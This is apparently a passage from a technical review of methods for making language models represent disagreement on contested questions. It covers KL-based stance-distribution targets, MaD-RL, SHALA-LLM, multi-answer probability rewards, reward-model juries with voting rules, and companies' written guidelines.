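Dierking and colleagues propose a way to control how often each view appears without changing the reward. They add a second penalty to the usual objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is the share of the policy's answers that express each view, q is the share that the developer wants, and λ is the weight of the new penalty. (The paper writes both weights as reciprocals.)

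They prove that the target changes only the total probability of each view. Within a view, the texts keep the relative probabilities that they would have had under the ordinary objective. If p₀ is a view's share under that objective, its new share is proportional to

p₀^(1−α) · q^α, with α = λ/(λ + β).

So the reward can favour well-argued answers over badly argued ones, while the target controls how often each side appears. A view also doesn't appear more often just because it can be worded in more ways.

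The new penalty needs a large weight to make much difference. In the earlier example of coffee and tea, with β at 0.1, the ordinary optimum recommended coffee 99.98% of the time, although only 70% of people preferred it. With a target of 70% and λ equal to β, the policy still recommends coffee 99% of the time. That share falls to 83% when λ is nine times β and to 72% when λ is 99 times β.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two language models as judges. One decides whether a prompt bears on the value in question, and the other places each answer on a scale between the value's two ends. The method then pools the answers to all relevant prompts and compares their distribution with the target. A policy could therefore meet an evenly split target by giving individualist answers to every question about work and collectivist answers to every question about family, without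 ever varying its answer to any one question. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling because they think the mix across prompts is what matters in use. That may be right for a value as broad as individualism, but the pooled distribution doesn't show how people divide over a particular question.

They tested the method in only two settings and describe these tests as preliminary. In each, the reward favoured one end of one value and the target concerned a different value. The policy adopted the rewarded end, and its answers on the other value moved closer to the target. The harder case, in which the reward takes a side in the same dispute that the target is supposed to balance, remains largely untested.

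*MaD-RL*, which rewards categories that fall short of their target share, has larger experiments, though none on opinions. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model drifted towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and Spanish on the other, and largely returned to Python on the programming problems. With the target added, its answers were split almost evenly among the languages.

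This control lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, probably in part because the model is better in some languages than others. A policy that must argue for every side of a dispute could see a similar drop in performance if it argues some sides less well.

*MaD-RL* also has trouble with rare categories. When every answer in a group falls into the same category, all of them receive the same target reward, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group average. Nothing then moves the policy back towards a view it has stopped expressing. The researchers began with supervised training that made all five categories reasonably common, yet in some runs a wanted category still fell below 2%. Both methods also require someone to choose the target, and Dierking and colleagues leave how to choose it to future work.

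### Stating the disagreement

A policy can report a disagreement instead of acting it out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, train a model to write down what share of people would choose each label for an item, for instance whether one sentence follows from another. The reward is

H · (1 − D),

where D is the distance between the stated shares and the annotators' actual ones, and H measures how evenly the annotators divided, from 0 for a unanimous item to 1 for an even split across all labels.

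The best results came from ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with 100 annotators each. The average distance was 0.38 before training, 0.48 after training on majority labels, and 0.18 after training with the new reward. The new reward also made the model better at picking the most popular label, with 77% accuracy compared with 70% under majority labels. On recordings of emotional speech, which had between 5 and 12 annotators each, the distance fell only from 0.58 to 0.54.

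Wu and colleagues included H so that the model would learn more from divided items, but GRPO removes nearly all of its effect. H is the same for every response in a group, so it scales each reward's deviation from the group mean and the group's standard deviation equally, and it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. The main exception is a unanimous item, where H is zero and the model learns nothing. Without H, the distance was 0.19 and the accuracy 74%, so the small gains from including it may come from skipping unanimous items or from chance. The policy received information about disagreement through D, which differs between good and bad answers.

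This approach turns a contested question into a factual one. People disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat, but "what share of adults think it is wrong to eat meat?" has a right answer. A reward can separate good estimates from bad ones as sharply as it separates right from wrong answers to other factual questions.

The developer doesn't need to know the shares in advance. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers in one response and give each a probability. The reward adds a point for every correct answer and subtracts the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an answer is correct 70% of the time. The average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1, so the model does best by stating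 the true probability.

The same rule should work for votes. If one randomly chosen person accepts or rejects each answer, the model minimises its average penalty by stating the share of people who would accept that answer. Training then needs only the mean reward, because the disagreement affects which stated share has the highest mean.

Puri and colleagues tested their method on factual questions and on code. In medical diagnosis, where several conditions can fit the same symptoms, the model's lists of three contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses. Three separate answers from a model trained to give one answer with a probability averaged 0.65 and used more than twice as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming problems, the first answer improved from 27% correct to 48%, so the loss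 isn't inevitable.

### Separate reward models and a vote

Freedman keeps disagreement out of the language model's training. Each person's reward model is a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions. When a user asks something, the language model proposes several answers, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, developers can add jurors by fitting a few weights for each new person, without changing the language model.

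(An ensemble calibrated to reproduce people's votes on pairs would also keep several reward functions, but its members needn't correspond to actual people.)

The voting rule can decide the result. Suppose 40% of jurors rank the answers about meat as yes, survey, no, another 40% rank them as no, survey, yes, and the remaining 20% as survey, yes, no. Freedman's preferred rule, instant runoff, eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, which is the survey, and the firm yes then wins by 60 to 40. Copeland's method, which counts victories in pairwise contests, picks the survey because 60% prefer it to each firm answer, and the Borda count also picks the survey. Freedman favours instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't change its result, and language models produce many near-copies.

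Freedman argues that an explicit vote is better than the implicit one in a pooled reward model, because people can inspect it and dispute the voting rule. This is an advantage, but the experiments so far use simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The results show that the jury's membership and the voting rule can change outcomes substantially, but they do not establish how well personal reward models would stand in for living people.

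### Written rules

Large AI companies also write down how their models should answer contested questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public set of instructions for its models, distinguishes several kinds of question. On factual questions, a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, it can just chat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give the relevant context and the range of views without taking a stance, but it should plainly call genocide and slavery wrong. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" on questions where no valid opposing view exists, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

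The default for moral questions is thus close to Overton pluralism. OpenAI adds steerability by saying that a model should generally argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks. Its rules on objectivity don't call for a model to vary its answers in proportion to public opinion. The nearest thing is an approved reply in which the model flips an imaginary coin when a user insists that it pick a side.

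When several views deserve mention, OpenAI wants the attention each receives to match both how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. The two can conflict, as they do for vaccines and autism, but the rule for factual questions puts the evidence first in that case. A question about compulsory vaccination is harder because the rules for factual and moral questions both apply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the rules that covered false premises and conversations with teenagers, among other things, and list no change specific to contested questions.

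Anthropic has similar rules for Claude, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had put them in the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and be able to describe an opposing view well enough that its supporters would recognise it as their own. A system prompt works without any reward and a developer can rewrite it quickly, so it is a convenient place for judgements that may need revising.

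Written rules can also shape training. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's vision for Claude, is the final authority on the model's intended values and is central to its training. Anthropic has Claude use the document to construct synthetic training data, so such guidance can reach the policy through examples, without a panel of raters voting on each response.

Someone still has to judge whether an answer follows the rules, and the result depends on the grader. In November 2025, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed 94% of the time, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes two grader models that applied the same instructions differently. When both sides of an issue received helpful answers but one was better argued, Claude tended to mark the pair as uneven,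 giving such differences more weight than the other grader did. If a developer used these grades as a reward, the choice of grader would partly determine what kind of balance the policy learned.

The rules also reflect the views of the people who write them. OpenAI tried to check its own rules by having about 1,000 people review model behaviour on value-laden topics. Where the participants' preferences differed from the rules, OpenAI clarified or changed some rules and declined other changes as impractical. The participants lived in 19 countries, but about a third were in the United States and all had to be able to read English.
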